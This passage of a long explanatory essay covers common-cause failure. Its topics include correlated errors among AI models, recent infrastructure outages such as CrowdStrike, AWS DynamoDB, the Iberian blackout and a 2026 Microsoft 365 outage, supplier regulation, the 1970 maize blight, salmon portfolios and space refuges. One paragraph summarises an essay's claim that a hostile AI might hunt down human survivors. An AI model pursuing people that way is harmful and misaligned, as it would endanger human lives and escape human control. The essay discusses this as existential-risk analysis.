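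Giving each model a different part of the evidence looks more promising. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, reports that this prevents herding and leads models to revise their forecasts more substantially than when they all read the same material. It also reports that discussion improves accuracy in groups of different models but not in groups of copies of the same model. Changing the instructions may also help somewhat. In *Monoculture or Multiplicity*, Gorecki and Hardt tested 50 models and found real similarity between them, but also some variation when the wording of the prompt changed.

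### From quizzes to catastrophes

A correlation measured on ordinary questions is weak evidence about rare ones. Suppose two models each fail independently on 1 per cent of ordinary cases, and one situation in 100,000 makes both fail. Their failures would have a correlation of only about 0.001, and a test as long as Helm's would have a 13 per cent chance of including even one such situation. If only that situation can cause a catastrophe, the second model adds no protection, although the test would make it look like an ideal backup. For the same reason, estimates based on routine failures of diesel generators did not account for the Fukushima flood.

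Quiz results can also overstate how often models would fail together in an emergency. Models that choose the same wrong answer in a law exam might still disagree about whether to shut down a reactor, and the disagreement could alert an operator. The results are therefore good evidence that buyers shouldn't assume models fail independently just because different companies sell them, but they don't establish the probability that every model fails in an emergency. The trading experiment more closely resembles a catastrophe, because one false message misleads every trader at once and an attacker could search for such a message, but the market was imaginary and the researchers chose the form of the attack.

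The protection also depends on how people combine the answers. At least one of the fifteen models was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions on Colombian law, far more than their majority vote got right. If a person investigated whenever one model dissented, they could catch many errors that a vote would miss, but they would also investigate many false alarms. On the other 1.6 per cent of questions, every model was wrong. If the models' errors were independent and each model were right only half the time, all fifteen would be wrong on about 0.003 per cent of questions.

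## Outages of concentrated infrastructure, and the remedies tried

Operators of large shared systems guard against common-cause failures by installing backups, dividing their systems into compartments and testing changes before releasing them. In four recent outages, a measure meant to protect the system helped cause the failure.

### A security update

CrowdStrike is an American company whose Falcon software watches computers for signs of an attack. On 19 July 2024 it sent its Windows customers a small file to help Falcon recognise a new attack technique. According to CrowdStrike's root cause analysis, the file made Falcon check 21 pieces of information, but Falcon's own code supplied only 20. Falcon then tried to read the missing item from memory outside its list. Because Falcon runs in the core of Windows, the error crashed the whole computer. The fault had stayed hidden for months because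 earlier files had not made Falcon check the 21st item. A checking program had approved the new file because it was built on the wrong assumption that all 21 items would be supplied.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers had crashed, less than 1 per cent of those running Windows. But many airlines, banks and hospitals use this kind of software, so the effects were disproportionately large. Delta Air Lines alone cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days. A standby server offered no protection if it also ran Falcon and received the same file.

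Withdrawing the file did not fix most of the computers, which crashed again whenever they restarted. Technicians usually had to delete the file by hand, one machine at a time. After ten days, about 99 per cent of the Windows machines running CrowdStrike's software were back online. Recovery was possible because computers running other operating systems still worked and because the fault left the data on the disks intact, although a file that erased disks could have spread just as quickly.

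### Three copies of one program

Many websites and apps run on computers rented from Amazon. One of Amazon's most important groups of data centres is in northern Virginia, where a program maintains the internet addresses of a database called DynamoDB. Three copies of the program run independently, so that if one fails, the others can continue.

Amazon's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) reports that on the night of 19 October 2025, one copy of the program that updates DynamoDB's addresses fell behind. A second copy installed a new list of addresses and began deleting old lists. The slow copy then replaced the new list with an old one, which the second copy deleted. This left DynamoDB without any address, and the program could not repair the damage automatically. Running only one copy would have avoided this conflict, but that copy would have been a single point of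 failure.

Engineers restored the addresses in less than three hours, but full recovery took about fourteen. The system that manages Amazon's rented computers had lost contact with many of them and became overloaded when it tried to reconnect to them all at once. Automatic health checks then removed working machines from service because their network settings had not yet arrived.

Amazon does not publish how many people depend on these data centres. Downdetector, a site where users report faults, received about 17 million reports. Amazon's other regions continued to run, and customers with copies of their DynamoDB tables there could use those copies, although they were not always up to date. The fault cut off access to the database but did not damage its contents.

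### Spain, Portugal and their neighbours

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal, where more than 50 million people live, lost almost all their electricity. An expert panel convened by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, found that the grid had collapsed because its voltage rose too high.

Power stations can help hold voltage down, but they disconnect when it rises too far, to protect their equipment. Each disconnection can push the voltage higher for the rest. In the half-hour before the blackout, operators had calmed two bouts of instability by reducing exports to France and connecting more power lines, both of which tended to raise the voltage. At 12:32:57 a group of generators near Granada disconnected, and 27 seconds later the grid had collapsed. The peninsula had hundreds of power stations, but they all faced the same rising voltage and had similar protective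 equipment.

The links between countries spread the failure and later helped to end it. Portugal's grid was tightly connected to Spain's and collapsed with it. The main lines to France disconnected automatically, which cut Spain off from help but kept the blackout from spreading across Europe. Eleven minutes after the collapse, Spain began receiving power from France through one of these lines, and at 13:04 it began receiving power from Morocco too. Operators used this power and hydroelectric stations that can start without an outside supply to restart the grid piece by piece. Portugal's transmission grid was working again soon after midnight and Spain's by about four in the morning.

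Backup generators kept most hospitals running, and the power returned before fuel shortages became widespread. But Spanish newspapers reported several deaths, including three members of one family who had apparently inhaled fumes from a generator.

### A day without email

Microsoft 365, a set of office services, has more than 450 million paid commercial seats (Kehoe, 2026, *Microsoft Outage Exposes Concentration Risks in Digital Infrastructure*). On 12 November 2026, most users of its email service, Exchange Online, lost access to their mailboxes. Within an hour, Downdetector had received reports from 74 countries and territories (Stanciuc, 2026, *Microsoft's Outlook and Teams outage passes 12 hours*, written during the outage).

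Requests to Microsoft 365 pass through gateway servers. In July 2026 Microsoft had installed a defective fix on them. Under some heavy loads, processes blocked one another until the server stopped responding. ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) reports the explanation given by Charles Lamanna, a Microsoft executive. The fix had reached servers worldwide over several weeks and then caused no trouble for more than three months. Microsoft's load tests missed the defect because they used different traffic and mostly weaker machines, on which the problem was less severe.

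Microsoft has two gateway systems of different designs, so that many services can switch between them. About fifteen hours before the outage, Teams, Microsoft's chat and meeting service, switched to the gateway that also carried Exchange Online. Nearly 14 per cent of that gateway's capacity was out of service. Lamanna attributed this to an unrelated issue the previous day, but Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) attributes it to planned maintenance. Even without Teams, each remaining server would have had to carry about 16 per cent more traffic.

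Servers began to fail at the busiest time of the North American day. The system redirected their traffic to the servers that still worked, which then failed too. In less than two hours, more than 80 per cent of the servers in North America had stopped responding, according to El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026). Each surviving server would then have had to do the work of five. Sharing the load helped only while the system had enough spare capacity, as in Acemoglu's model of banks. Barriers between groups of servers should have contained the failure, but a separate fault had disabled them, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors*.

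The second gateway did protect some services. Teams chats and meetings worked for most of the outage. Head Topics' *Microsoft365大規模障害の原因は設計上の欠陥と負荷集中による連鎖停止* (2026), a Japanese summary, says this was because they could switch away from the failed gateway, whereas Exchange Online could not. If that is right, the connection between the gateways both helped start the outage and limited its effects.

Servers that came back online failed again as soon as they received the waiting requests. Engineers therefore had to remove servers in groups, restart them, install a fix, restart them again and then gradually restore traffic. The outage lasted 23 hours and 50 minutes overall, but Redmond (2026), in *The Great Exchange Online Outage of November 2026*, reports that it lasted nearly 18 hours for his own organisation.

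Email survived the outage because mail servers keep messages they cannot deliver and try again later. Microsoft extended Exchange Online's retry period from 24 hours to 48, and found no business messages that had been permanently lost. The outage lasted 23 hours and 50 minutes, just under the original limit, and the backlog took longer to clear.

Delays can still harm people permanently. IBTimes Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026) reports that British hospitals cancelled some operations and that the outage disrupted urgent referrals, including some for cancer. Nobody yet knows whether this harmed any patient's health.

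Estimates of the financial loss vary widely. Howard (2026), in *Insurance Loss Estimates for Microsoft Outage Range From $100M to $700M*, collected early estimates of what insurers would pay. According to Actuarial Post's *Less than $100m estimated losses from Microsoft outage*, the risk analysis firm CyberCube thought insured losses would most likely be below $100 million, with a cautious upper limit of $350 million. Insured losses are a poor measure of the harm because, according to Báo Mới's *Sự cố Microsoft 365*, many policies do not cover accidental failures at suppliers, which partly explains the low estimates. The Anderson Economic Group put the total loss at about $7 billion, or about $16 for each paid seat.

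### A loss that could not be reversed

In September 2025, a fire at a South Korean government data centre in Daejeon destroyed G-Drive, an online store for civil servants' work files that held about 858 terabytes of data. The government had no separate backup and said the system was too large to back up. Other government services returned over the following weeks, but files that existed only on G-Drive were lost.

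The Microsoft outage affected far more people, but the Daejeon fire did more lasting damage to those whose only copies of their data burned. How much users lose for good depends on whether a usable copy exists somewhere the same event cannot reach, so the number who lose a service does not measure it. A copy can also be much cheaper than a second working system, because it does not have to serve users every day.

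### Small outages

Journalists report a failure that stops a thousand hospitals at once, but they usually ignore a thousand separate failures that each stop one. User reports can also mislead. During the Microsoft outage, Downdetector's reports about Gmail rose to more than forty times their normal level. Kehoe attributes this to Gmail users who assumed their own service was at fault when their messages to Outlook bounced.

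Direct comparisons of downtime are scarce, and some come from companies that sell the services being compared. In 2008 Google, citing the research firm Radicati Group, claimed that organisations running their own email lost 30 to 60 minutes a month to unplanned outages and another 36 to 90 minutes to planned ones. It said Gmail lost 10 to 15 minutes a month. At those rates, an organisation running its own server would be without email for about 13 to 30 hours a year. A day-long outage at Microsoft falls within that range, and if it happened once a decade, it would add only about two and a half hours of downtime to an average year.

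These figures are old and favour the company that published them. They also combine planned maintenance, which can be done at night, with failures during the working day. But they show that a large provider can have a spectacular outage and still have a better average record than small providers.

The Canary Islands, which have no cable to mainland Spain, kept their power on the day of the Iberian blackout. But all of Tenerife lost power in September 2019 and again in July 2020, and La Palma lost it in June 2025, six weeks after the mainland did. An isolated island grid is protected from failures elsewhere, but it cannot import electricity when its own power station fails.

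Large providers also have a better security record in some respects. In early 2021 attackers broke into tens of thousands of organisations through flaws in Exchange Server, the version of Microsoft's email software that organisations run on their own machines. Exchange Online, which Microsoft hosts, was not affected. Microsoft released patches on 2 March, when nearly 400,000 servers needed them, and about 82,000 were still unpatched ten days later. One provider can patch a service for all its customers, whereas thousands of small organisations each have to notice the warning and act on it.

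But Exchange Online has had serious security failures of its own. In 2023 attackers obtained a Microsoft signing key and used it to forge proof of identity and enter accounts belonging to 22 organisations and more than 500 people. The United States Cyber Safety Review Board judged that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion. The attackers chose a small number of valuable targets, but such a key might have opened more accounts than they entered.

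These attacks are not a fair test of large providers against small ones. The servers exploited in 2021 had thousands of owners and no central maintenance, but they ran the same software and so shared its flaws. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about small providers that use different software. It does suggest that dividing ownership while keeping the same design can combine the disadvantages of concentration and diversification.

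Smaller providers can also fail in ways that increase concentration. In December 2022 criminals encrypted the Exchange service of Rackspace, a hosting company that ran email for many small firms. Rackspace moved customers to Microsoft 365 instead of rebuilding the service.

### The argument over monoculture

In *CyberInsecurity*, Geer, Bace, Gutmann and colleagues (2003) gave the best-known warning about software monoculture, at a time when Microsoft's dominance was mainly in desktop computers. They argued that a flaw in Windows could let one attack spread through most of the world's computers. They also thought Microsoft's efforts to keep its customers made its software more complex and so less secure. They proposed that no operating system should run on more than half of the computers in a government or a critical industry.

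Birman and Schneider (2009) replied in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* that the risk of a monoculture depends on the kind of attack. A monoculture can help against attacks that exploit configuration mistakes, because experts can work out one safe configuration and apply it everywhere. An organisation with five systems needs experts in all five and has more chances to make a mistake.

Other attacks exploit flaws in the program itself. Birman and Schneider accepted that identical software is dangerous in these cases, and proposed creating diversity automatically. A computer can rearrange a program's memory at random, so an attack written for one copy often fails on another. Users and administrators still see the same program. A third kind of attack abuses trust, as when an employee misuses a legitimate password, and neither uniform nor varied software does much to stop it.

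This is a strong argument against buying different systems for the sake of variety. It is stronger inside a single organisation, where an intruder may need only one way in. If an office runs two operating systems and a flaw in either would expose the same files, it has a series system, which fails when any one part fails. Two offices that use different systems and keep separate files are less likely to fall to the same attack. Society can therefore gain from variety between organisations even when variety within each organisation makes that organisation less secure.

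Birman and Schneider's answer applies less well to accidents than to attacks. Rearranging memory can stop an attacker from taking control of a computer, but often by making the program crash. It would not have fixed the CrowdStrike update, which was missing a 21st item. They rightly valued central management for applying safe settings everywhere, but it can also spread a faulty setting to every machine.

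The limit that Geer and colleagues proposed would not have prevented the CrowdStrike outage either. CrowdStrike's software crashed fewer than one in a hundred Windows computers, but those computers supported a large part of air travel and health care. A regulator would have to measure how many important functions depend on a supplier, because market share can be a poor guide.

### Staged updates and partitions

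Releasing an update in stages is one of the easiest ways to limit a shared fault. If CrowdStrike had first sent its file to 1 per cent of the computers that crashed, the file would have crashed about 85,000 instead of 8.5 million, provided that engineers noticed the fault before releasing it more widely. CrowdStrike adopted staged releases for such files after the outage and gave customers more control over when they receive them. The main drawback is delay. Security updates often respond to attacks already under way, so holding one back for a few hours may leave millions of computers exposed. The right pace depends on whether the attack or the update is more likely to do harm.

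Staged releases can miss defects that appear only under particular conditions. Microsoft released its July fix gradually, but the defect appeared only with a certain combination of traffic, hardware and spare capacity. Longer stages would have helped only if that combination had arisen during one of them. Tests on the newest machines with realistic traffic would have had a better chance of catching the defect.

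Partitions can limit the damage from faults that testing misses. Microsoft plans to make its failure zones smaller, divide the gateway's capacity and change how Teams switches between gateways, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (2026). If twenty groups of servers each carry a twentieth of the traffic and cannot pass it to one another, an overload in one group stops about 5 per cent of the service. But each group needs its own spare capacity, like the separate groups of banks in Acemoglu's model. Partitions also don't help if a defect hits every group at once.

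The results of Microsoft's fixes are not yet known. Its next steps continue into 2027, and some have no date, according to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* (2026). The gateway's earlier barriers failed when Microsoft needed them, so the company will have to test the new ones under overload.

### A second provider

Suppose a bank's cloud provider is down for ten hours in an average year, and the bank considers adding a second provider with the same record.

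| Arrangement | Average downtime a year |
|---|---|
| One provider | 10 hours |
| Two providers, and the bank needs both | About 20 hours |
| Either provider is enough, and failures are independent | 41 seconds |
| Either provider is enough, but they share a tenth of their downtime | About 1 hour |
| The same, but one attempted switch in five fails | About 2.8 hours |

The second row describes a bank that keeps its customers' accounts with one provider and its login system with the other. This spreads its spending over two companies but doubles its downtime. The last row assumes that if a switch fails, the bank stays offline until the first provider recovers. Rehearsing the switch could then reduce its downtime more than adding a third provider would.

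UniSuper, an Australian pension fund with more than 600,000 members, kept copies of its systems in two of Google Cloud's regions. In May 2024, an error Google had made in setting up the fund's service caused both copies to be deleted automatically. Using two regions protected UniSuper against a fire or a power cut, but not against a mistake affecting its whole subscription. Backups with another provider helped the fund recover, and members regained access to their accounts after about a week.

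Two companies may also rent space in the same data centre, use the same security software or rely on the same service to check passwords, so one failure can disrupt both. During the Microsoft outage, switching to ChatGPT or Claude to search work email would have helped little, because the tools that connect both assistants to Microsoft 365 were also returning errors. A bank can find some of these shared dependencies by asking its suppliers about their own suppliers, but the most reliable test is to switch off the first provider and see what stops working.

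A backup may also fail because too many customers need it at once. If a provider with 30 per cent of a market fails and all its customers move to its competitors, the competitors' load rises by about 43 per cent. Each customer may have successfully tested switching providers alone, but not at the same time as everyone else. Microsoft's gateways had a similar weakness on a smaller scale.

Running complete systems with two providers is expensive. Engineers have to learn both, keep the data consistent and often avoid features that only one provider offers. The extra complexity can itself cause outages, so a small organisation may do better with one good provider and an independent copy of its data. The case for two providers is stronger for payments or emergency calls, which cannot wait a day.

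Wraight (2026) reports in *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* that Form3, a British payments company, runs its services on several cloud providers at once. This protects its customers against the failure of one cloud provider, but they still depend on Form3. In November 2026 the British government named Form3 as a supplier whose failure could disrupt many financial firms.

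### Working without the service

Many organisations got through the Microsoft outage by using older technology. Some British health staff wrote patient records on paper, and financial firms in Taiwan confirmed some trades by fax, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *عطل «مايكروسوفت» يكلّف شركات التأمين ما يصل إلى 500 مليون دولار*. British police advised people to phone with urgent concerns.

Paper forms and telephone lines cost far less than a second cloud system and share few of a cloud system's faults. They are also much slower, so they work best when an organisation decides in advance which tasks must continue. Staff need to practise using them, and they have to be separate from the main system. For example, a hospital that keeps its emergency telephone list in its email system will lose both if that system fails.

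Some organisations still run email on their own machines using Exchange Server, which the November outage did not affect (Deutscher, 2026, *Massive Microsoft outage disrupts businesses, government agencies worldwide*). But attackers exploited this software in 2021. Keeping it only as a backup could be the worst choice, because an organisation that rarely uses a server may forget to update it.

### Rules for critical suppliers

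European and British regulators have begun to supervise the technology companies that banks and insurers depend on. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025. As of July 2026, 19 suppliers were designated as critical under DORA, according to National Law Review's *HM Treasury Designates Four Critical Third Parties to the UK Financial System* (2026). European supervisors can inspect these suppliers and issue recommendations. As a last resort, national regulators can order financial firms to stop using one of them.

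The United Kingdom designated its first critical third parties on 13 July 2026, naming the British or European arms of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle. On 17 November it added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3, bringing the total to nine. The suppliers must test their resilience, assess themselves regularly and report major incidents, according to Verdict's *UK to regulate major cloud firms to boost financial system resilience* (2026). Regulators can make and enforce rules for them. Parliament's Treasury Committee has said that the government may also need to designate AI firms, according to Mondaq's *UK Designates First Technology Providers Under The Critical Third Parties Regime* (2026).

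These rules could make a large supplier less likely to fail. The Bank of England's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties* (2026) also promises better communication during incidents, which could shorten recovery. But neither regime limits how many financial firms may use one supplier. DORA requires firms to consider the risk of concentration and plan how to leave a supplier, and British firms remain responsible for their own arrangements. Firms acting alone will probably diversify too little, because much of the benefit goes to the rest of the financial system.

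Microsoft was under both regimes when its email failed. The failure is weak evidence against them, because British supervision was only four months old and Microsoft had introduced the defect in the month supervision began. Supervision also covers only certain services to the financial sector, but the outage disrupted hospitals, courts and police forces as well.

DORA may eventually provide better evidence on how often large and small suppliers cause serious failures, at least within European finance. It requires financial firms to report major technology incidents, whoever supplied the system, and to keep a register of their technology contracts. Regulators could combine the incident reports and the registers to compare suppliers, but they would miss minor outages that firms do not have to report.

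## Evidence from crops, fisheries and isolated populations

Farming and ecology provide better evidence about irreversible errors than outages do. Most outages end when engineers repair the fault, but nobody can recover a lost harvest or an extinct species.

### The maize blight of 1970

To make hybrid maize seed, a company plants two inbred lines side by side and lets one pollinate the other. It must keep the second line from pollinating itself, and for years companies paid workers to pull off that line's tassels, the male flowers. In the 1940s breeders found a trait, now called Texas cytoplasm, that stops a plant from making working pollen. Maize inherits cytoplasm, the part of a cell outside the nucleus, from the seed-bearing parent. Bauer's *The Corn Blight Problem* reports that seed companies widely adopted the trait from the early 1960s to save the cost of detasselling, and that about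 85 to 90 per cent of American maize had it by 1970. Companies preferred it to other sources of sterility because it didn't break down in hot weather, according to Shike's *When the Corn Died*.

The trait also made maize highly susceptible to a new strain of the fungus that causes southern corn leaf blight, which had been a minor disease in the United States. The strain appeared in a few Midwestern fields in 1969 and spread from the south-eastern states to Minnesota and Ontario between February and August 1970. Some fields lost almost their entire crop. Bauer estimates that the total harvest fell about 700 million bushels, or 15 per cent, short of the original forecast, though drought caused part of the shortfall.

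The high-yielding hybrids that farmers had chosen shared a weakness. The National Research Council's *Managing Global Genetic Resources* (1993) explains why uniform crops are attractive. Breeders make steadier progress by crossing their best lines with each other than by bringing in unfamiliar plants, and uniform produce suits machinery and consumers. Better varieties accounted for about half of the growth in American yields of four major crops over several decades. Farmers rarely worry about vulnerability until their harvests suffer, because they expect breeders to supply a replacement.

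Few farmers could have seen how uniform the crop was. *Hybrid Seeds in History and Historiography* quotes Mooney, a critic of the seed industry, who argued in 1979 that the many brand names had disguised the uniformity. Art Hooker, a plant scientist who in the spring of 1970 warned of an epidemic, pointed out that American hybrids came from many different inbred lines and varied genetically, but nearly all had the same cytoplasm. Even a geneticist might therefore have been reassured by the number of varieties.

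The industry replaced the seed within two years. In 1971 it had enough resistant and partly resistant seed for about half the crop. The blight returned that year but was much less severe, which Bauer attributes mainly to cool, dry weather. Yields reached a record. By the 1972 planting season companies had returned to detasselling and the new strain was no longer a problem. Pataky (2020) reports that average yields were then 10 per cent higher than ever before. Texas cytoplasm could never have replaced ordinary maize completely, because a plant without pollen cannot reproduce alone. Breeders had to keep fertile versions of their lines to pollinate the sterile ones, and this unplanned backup helped make the switch quick.

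Specialists still disagree about whether the epidemic was a blunder. *Reconsidering the Lessons Learned from the 1970 Southern Corn Leaf Blight Epidemic* argues that it was an unusual and unlucky result of a useful invention. Don Duvick, chief maize breeder at the seed company Pioneer, said in MPR's *Crop seeds, part 1* (1984) that breeders hadn't known the trait carried the weakness. But *Southern Corn Leaf Blight* (Bruns, 2017) reports that the new strain had been discovered in the Philippines in 1961, eight years before it reached the Midwest. The case was not unique. *Comparative Genome Structure, Secondary Metabolite, and Effector Coding Capacity across Cochliobolus Pathogens* compares it with Victoria blight, an epidemic in oats that exploited another gene breeders had introduced less than 30 years earlier.

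This particular trait's dangerous side effect may have been bad luck, but the size of the loss depended on how much of the maize had the trait. If only 30 per cent of the crop had contained Texas cytoplasm and those plants had suffered just as badly, the national loss would have been about 5 per cent instead of 15. It would probably have been smaller still, because the fungus would have had fewer susceptible plants to spread through.

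Genetic variety protects against a disease only if some of the plants can resist it. The American chestnut was genetically varied, yet an imported fungus virtually destroyed it because the trees shared a susceptibility. According to the National Research Council, such cases are unusual among crops, where the more common danger is that many varieties rely on a single resistance gene.

Distance protected some crops from disease for a long time. When the Council wrote, rubber plantations in Africa and South-East Asia were still free of the leaf blight found in the tree's native Amazon, and Sigatoka disease did not reach Latin America's bananas until 1932. But isolation can also make a disease more deadly when it arrives, because a population that has never been exposed to it may have no resistance, as with the chestnuts and with Ireland's potatoes in the 1840s.

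### Salmon as a portfolio

Sockeye salmon hatch in fresh water, grow at sea and return to their home streams to breed. The journalist Doughton reported that the sockeye of Bristol Bay in Alaska form hundreds of populations, each adapted to its own river or stream. They also differ in how many years they spend in fresh water and at sea, so conditions that harm one population may spare another.

In 2010 Daniel Schindler and colleagues estimated that without this diversity, the total number of returning fish would vary more than twice as much, according to *Performance of salmon fishery portfolios across western North America* by Griffiths, Schindler and colleagues. A press release, Newswire.ca's *Nature Cover Study Provides New Standards for Reliable Fisheries*, adds that the fishery would have to close once every two or three years instead of once every 25.

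Closures increase faster than variation because they happen only in the worst years. If the size of the run followed a bell curve and closures happened once in 25 years, doubling the spread would cause them about once in five years. Schindler's estimate of the increase is larger and draws on five decades of data, but it is calculated for a hypothetical Bristol Bay with one population instead of hundreds.

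Moore, McClure and colleagues (2010), in *Synchronization and portfolio performance of threatened salmon*, found that more than 90 per cent of Chinook salmon populations in the Snake River, in the north-western United States, came to rise and fall more closely together over 40 years. Bristol Bay's sockeye showed no such general change. Hatcheries on the Snake bred more fish over the same period, but the timing alone doesn't prove that they caused the change.

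Griffiths and colleagues compared the reliability of fish runs in rivers from California to Alaska between 1985 and 2005, dividing the average number of returning fish by its standard deviation. Alaskan Chinook runs were about 2.5 times as reliable as those in the rest of the western United States. On the Snake River, 87 per cent of the variance came from populations rising and falling together. This percentage increases with the number of populations, so it can be high even when correlation is modest. Twenty equal populations with a correlation of only 0.35 would produce 87 per cent. Several Alaskan rivers had data for only one or a few populations, so their low percentages don't show that the populations there varied more independently.

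Low correlation between populations doesn't ensure low combined risk if each population is very unstable. Sockeye populations in Canada's Fraser River were only weakly correlated, yet their combined run was among the riskiest in the study.

Diversity can be a disadvantage in the short term. Greene, Hall and colleagues (2010), in *Improved viability of populations with diverse life history portfolios*, studied nine Bristol Bay populations. Those with more varied life histories grew more slowly over one or two generations but faster over longer periods. A manager who judged them on a few years of data would have favoured the less diverse populations, which grew more slowly in the long run.

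The way people fish can cancel some of the benefit. When boats catch mixed populations at sea, regulators may close a whole region to protect one weak population, even if the others are plentiful. Global Seafood Alliance's *Habitat protection, restoration action and reforms to fisheries management needed, scientists say* reports this problem and a proposed remedy, catching fish where their population is known. Mixed fishing turns a parallel system into a series system, because one failing population can stop the whole catch.

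Griffiths and colleagues say that diversification across rivers cannot protect salmon from a change that affects the whole ocean, and the Yukon may be a warning. They had included its Canadian part in their northern group, whose Chinook runs had been the most reliable over twenty years. Rahr et al. (2025), in *Strongholds for Pacific salmon*, now list the Yukon among several once-abundant rivers that have suffered declines and, more recently, sudden crashes.

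### Colonies that die out and return

Salmon populations stabilise a total catch, but separate populations can also keep a species alive when every one of them is doomed. The ecologist Richard Levins described how in 1969 with a model of a *metapopulation*, a group of local populations linked by occasional migration. Let p be the share of suitable sites that are occupied, e the rate at which local populations die out and c the rate at which each one sends out successful settlers when the other sites are empty. Then

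dp/dt = cp(1 − p) − ep

The first term is resettlement, which slows as empty sites become scarce, and the second is local extinction. The occupied share settles at 1 − e/c if c is greater than e, and falls to zero if c is smaller.

Suppose each colony of butterflies lasts ten years on average, so e is 0.1 a year. If c is 0.3, butterflies will occupy two thirds of the meadows in the long run, although no colony is permanent. If c falls to 0.08, the species disappears from every meadow.

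Levins's equation treats the number of sites as unlimited. With only a few, every colony may happen to die before any settlers arrive, so extinction is certain eventually. The average wait can still be very long. These figures assume that every meadow is occupied at the start and that colonies die out independently:

| Number of meadows | Average survival without resettlement | Average survival with c = 0.3 |
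|---|---|---|
| 10 | 29 years | about 550 years |
| 20 | 36 years | about 26,000 years |

Separation alone only delays extinction, and the delay grows very slowly as sites are added. Without resettlement, doubling the number of meadows extends the species' survival by seven years, and even a thousand meadows would sustain it for only about 75 years. With resettlement, doubling the number of meadows multiplies its survival time by almost 50.

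Causes that affect every colony at once limit this protection too. If droughts that kill every colony come once a century on average, the species will last less than a hundred years on average, however many meadows it occupies.

### Refuges and space settlement

Several writers have applied this reasoning to human survival. *Mitigating x-risk through modularity* describes a model by Anders Sandberg of many civilisations, in which some occasionally collapse and others resettle the empty places. At fairly reasonable rates of settlement, the group can last for an astronomically long time even though each civilisation remains vulnerable. But the model assumes that the civilisations' risks are fully independent, so it shows that spreading risk this way could work in principle, not that it would work for humanity.

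The essay also summarises Toby Ord's discussion of space settlement in *The Precipice*, his book on existential risk. Ord accepts that settlements beyond Earth would reduce some risks, but he doubts that they would do much about many of the most important ones over the next century, or be among the cheapest ways to reduce the others.

Suppose humanity has a 10 per cent chance of extinction this century, and nine tenths of that risk comes from hazards that could also reach Mars. A self-sufficient Martian city would then reduce the risk only to about 9 per cent. A city that needed spare parts from Earth would reduce it less, since it would fail soon after deliveries stopped.

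Greater distance can also make recovery impossible. In about 100 billion years, cosmic expansion will have divided the universe into regions that cannot affect one another. Disasters could then no longer spread between regions, but Ord notes that survivors in one region also couldn't resettle another where everyone had died.

Some of the essay's imagined refuges for particular hazards could share a design. Asteroid strikes, supervolcanic eruptions and nuclear war could all block sunlight, so a refuge that grew food without it might help against all three. A sealed dome that relied on sunlight would fail along with ordinary farms. According to the essay, separation should also help at least somewhat against pandemics, climate change and other environmental damage. No single refuge has to survive every disaster if its neighbours have time to resettle it before the next one.

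According to the essay, separation is unlikely to protect people from a hostile AI, which, unlike an asteroid, might look for survivors. People could be sent away at high speed to escape pursuit, but faster ships built later could overtake them, and weapons such as lasers travel faster still. They could also hide in a spacecraft disguised as an asteroid, but using its engines might reveal it. Even if one of these plans succeeded, the survivors would have nowhere safe to resettle. People who deliberately spread an engineered disease could also seek out refuges, so the essay's optimism about pandemics is less secure for engineered diseases than for natural ones.

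Cost is another difficulty. The essay's author knew of no estimate of how much a particular Martian settlement would reduce existential risk for its price. Few people would want to live in an isolated Antarctic base, and a refuge without willing residents may not last until a disaster comes. The essay suggests that many cities could instead each spend a little on becoming a haven from one kind of catastrophe. If ten such havens each had a 20 per cent chance of working, and their failures were independent, the chance that at least one worked would be 89 per cent. If all ten followed the same mistaken plan, the chance would be little better than for a single haven.

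Independent settlements might also create new dangers. They would have less to lose from a war with each other than trading partners do, and each might develop weapons that could reach the rest. If any settlement could release something that killed everyone everywhere, each new settlement would add to the risk, as each extra virus store does in the example of the hundred towns.

*Governing Boring Apocalypses* (Liu, Lauta and Maas, 2024) treats existential risk as the product of a hazard, people's vulnerability to it and their exposure to it. A remote refuge reduces exposure to an epidemic, but if the disease gets in, its inhabitants may be just as vulnerable as everyone else, as the chestnuts were. Liu and colleagues also warn that a simple technical remedy can give politicians an excuse to avoid harder changes. Refuges could do this if governments came to regard nuclear war as survivable.

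### Growing interdependence

Refuges would add separate parts to civilisation while its existing parts may be growing more dependent on each other. In *The Fragile World Hypothesis* (2020), Manheim argued that this trend could itself end in disaster. Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis concerns the invention of a technology that destroys civilisation by default. Manheim suggests that individually harmless technologies could have the same result, because each makes society rely on more things that can fail. He hypothesises that if technological development continues indefinitely, a shock large enough to cause complete collapse becomes almost certain.

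He compares two farms. The older one needed a family, a blacksmith and some draft animals, and its owners could often borrow from neighbours when something went wrong. A modern farm may need satellite positioning, specialised computer chips and irrigation software running on distant servers. A farm that stops whenever any one input fails is a series system. With three inputs that each fail independently in 1 per cent of years, it would stop in about 3 per cent of years. With thirty such inputs, it would stop in about 26 per cent.

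This calculation exaggerates the danger if a farm can replace a failed input. Manheim acknowledges that real dependencies are more complicated and thinks the risk is probably not yet critical. Modern connections also provide help that the older farm lacked, such as food from another continent after a bad harvest. The two-farm example is therefore not enough to determine whether interdependence has made collapse more likely. That would require comparing the failures interdependence spreads with those it relieves.

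Manheim says that his hypothesis fails if any of its assumptions is false. New technology must keep favouring efficiency over resilience in at least one critical system, such as agriculture or transport. Society must not become so rich that it can easily afford spare capacity everywhere. Some weaknesses must also remain hard to find in advance. He considers computer networks a partial exception to the trend because engineers design them to survive failures, but he points out that engineers design for the faults they expect.

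Texas cytoplasm fits the first and third assumptions well, because it made seed cheaper and had a weakness that breeders overlooked. The recovery fits the hypothesis less well, because the large, connected seed industry that had spread the trait across the country also replaced it in two years. This required fertile plants and enough people to detassel them by hand. Manheim worries that such alternatives disappear as systems become more efficient. For instance, a dairy farm that keeps its records only on a supplier's servers may not know how much feed it has when those servers fail.

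## Historical cases of one decision-maker and of many

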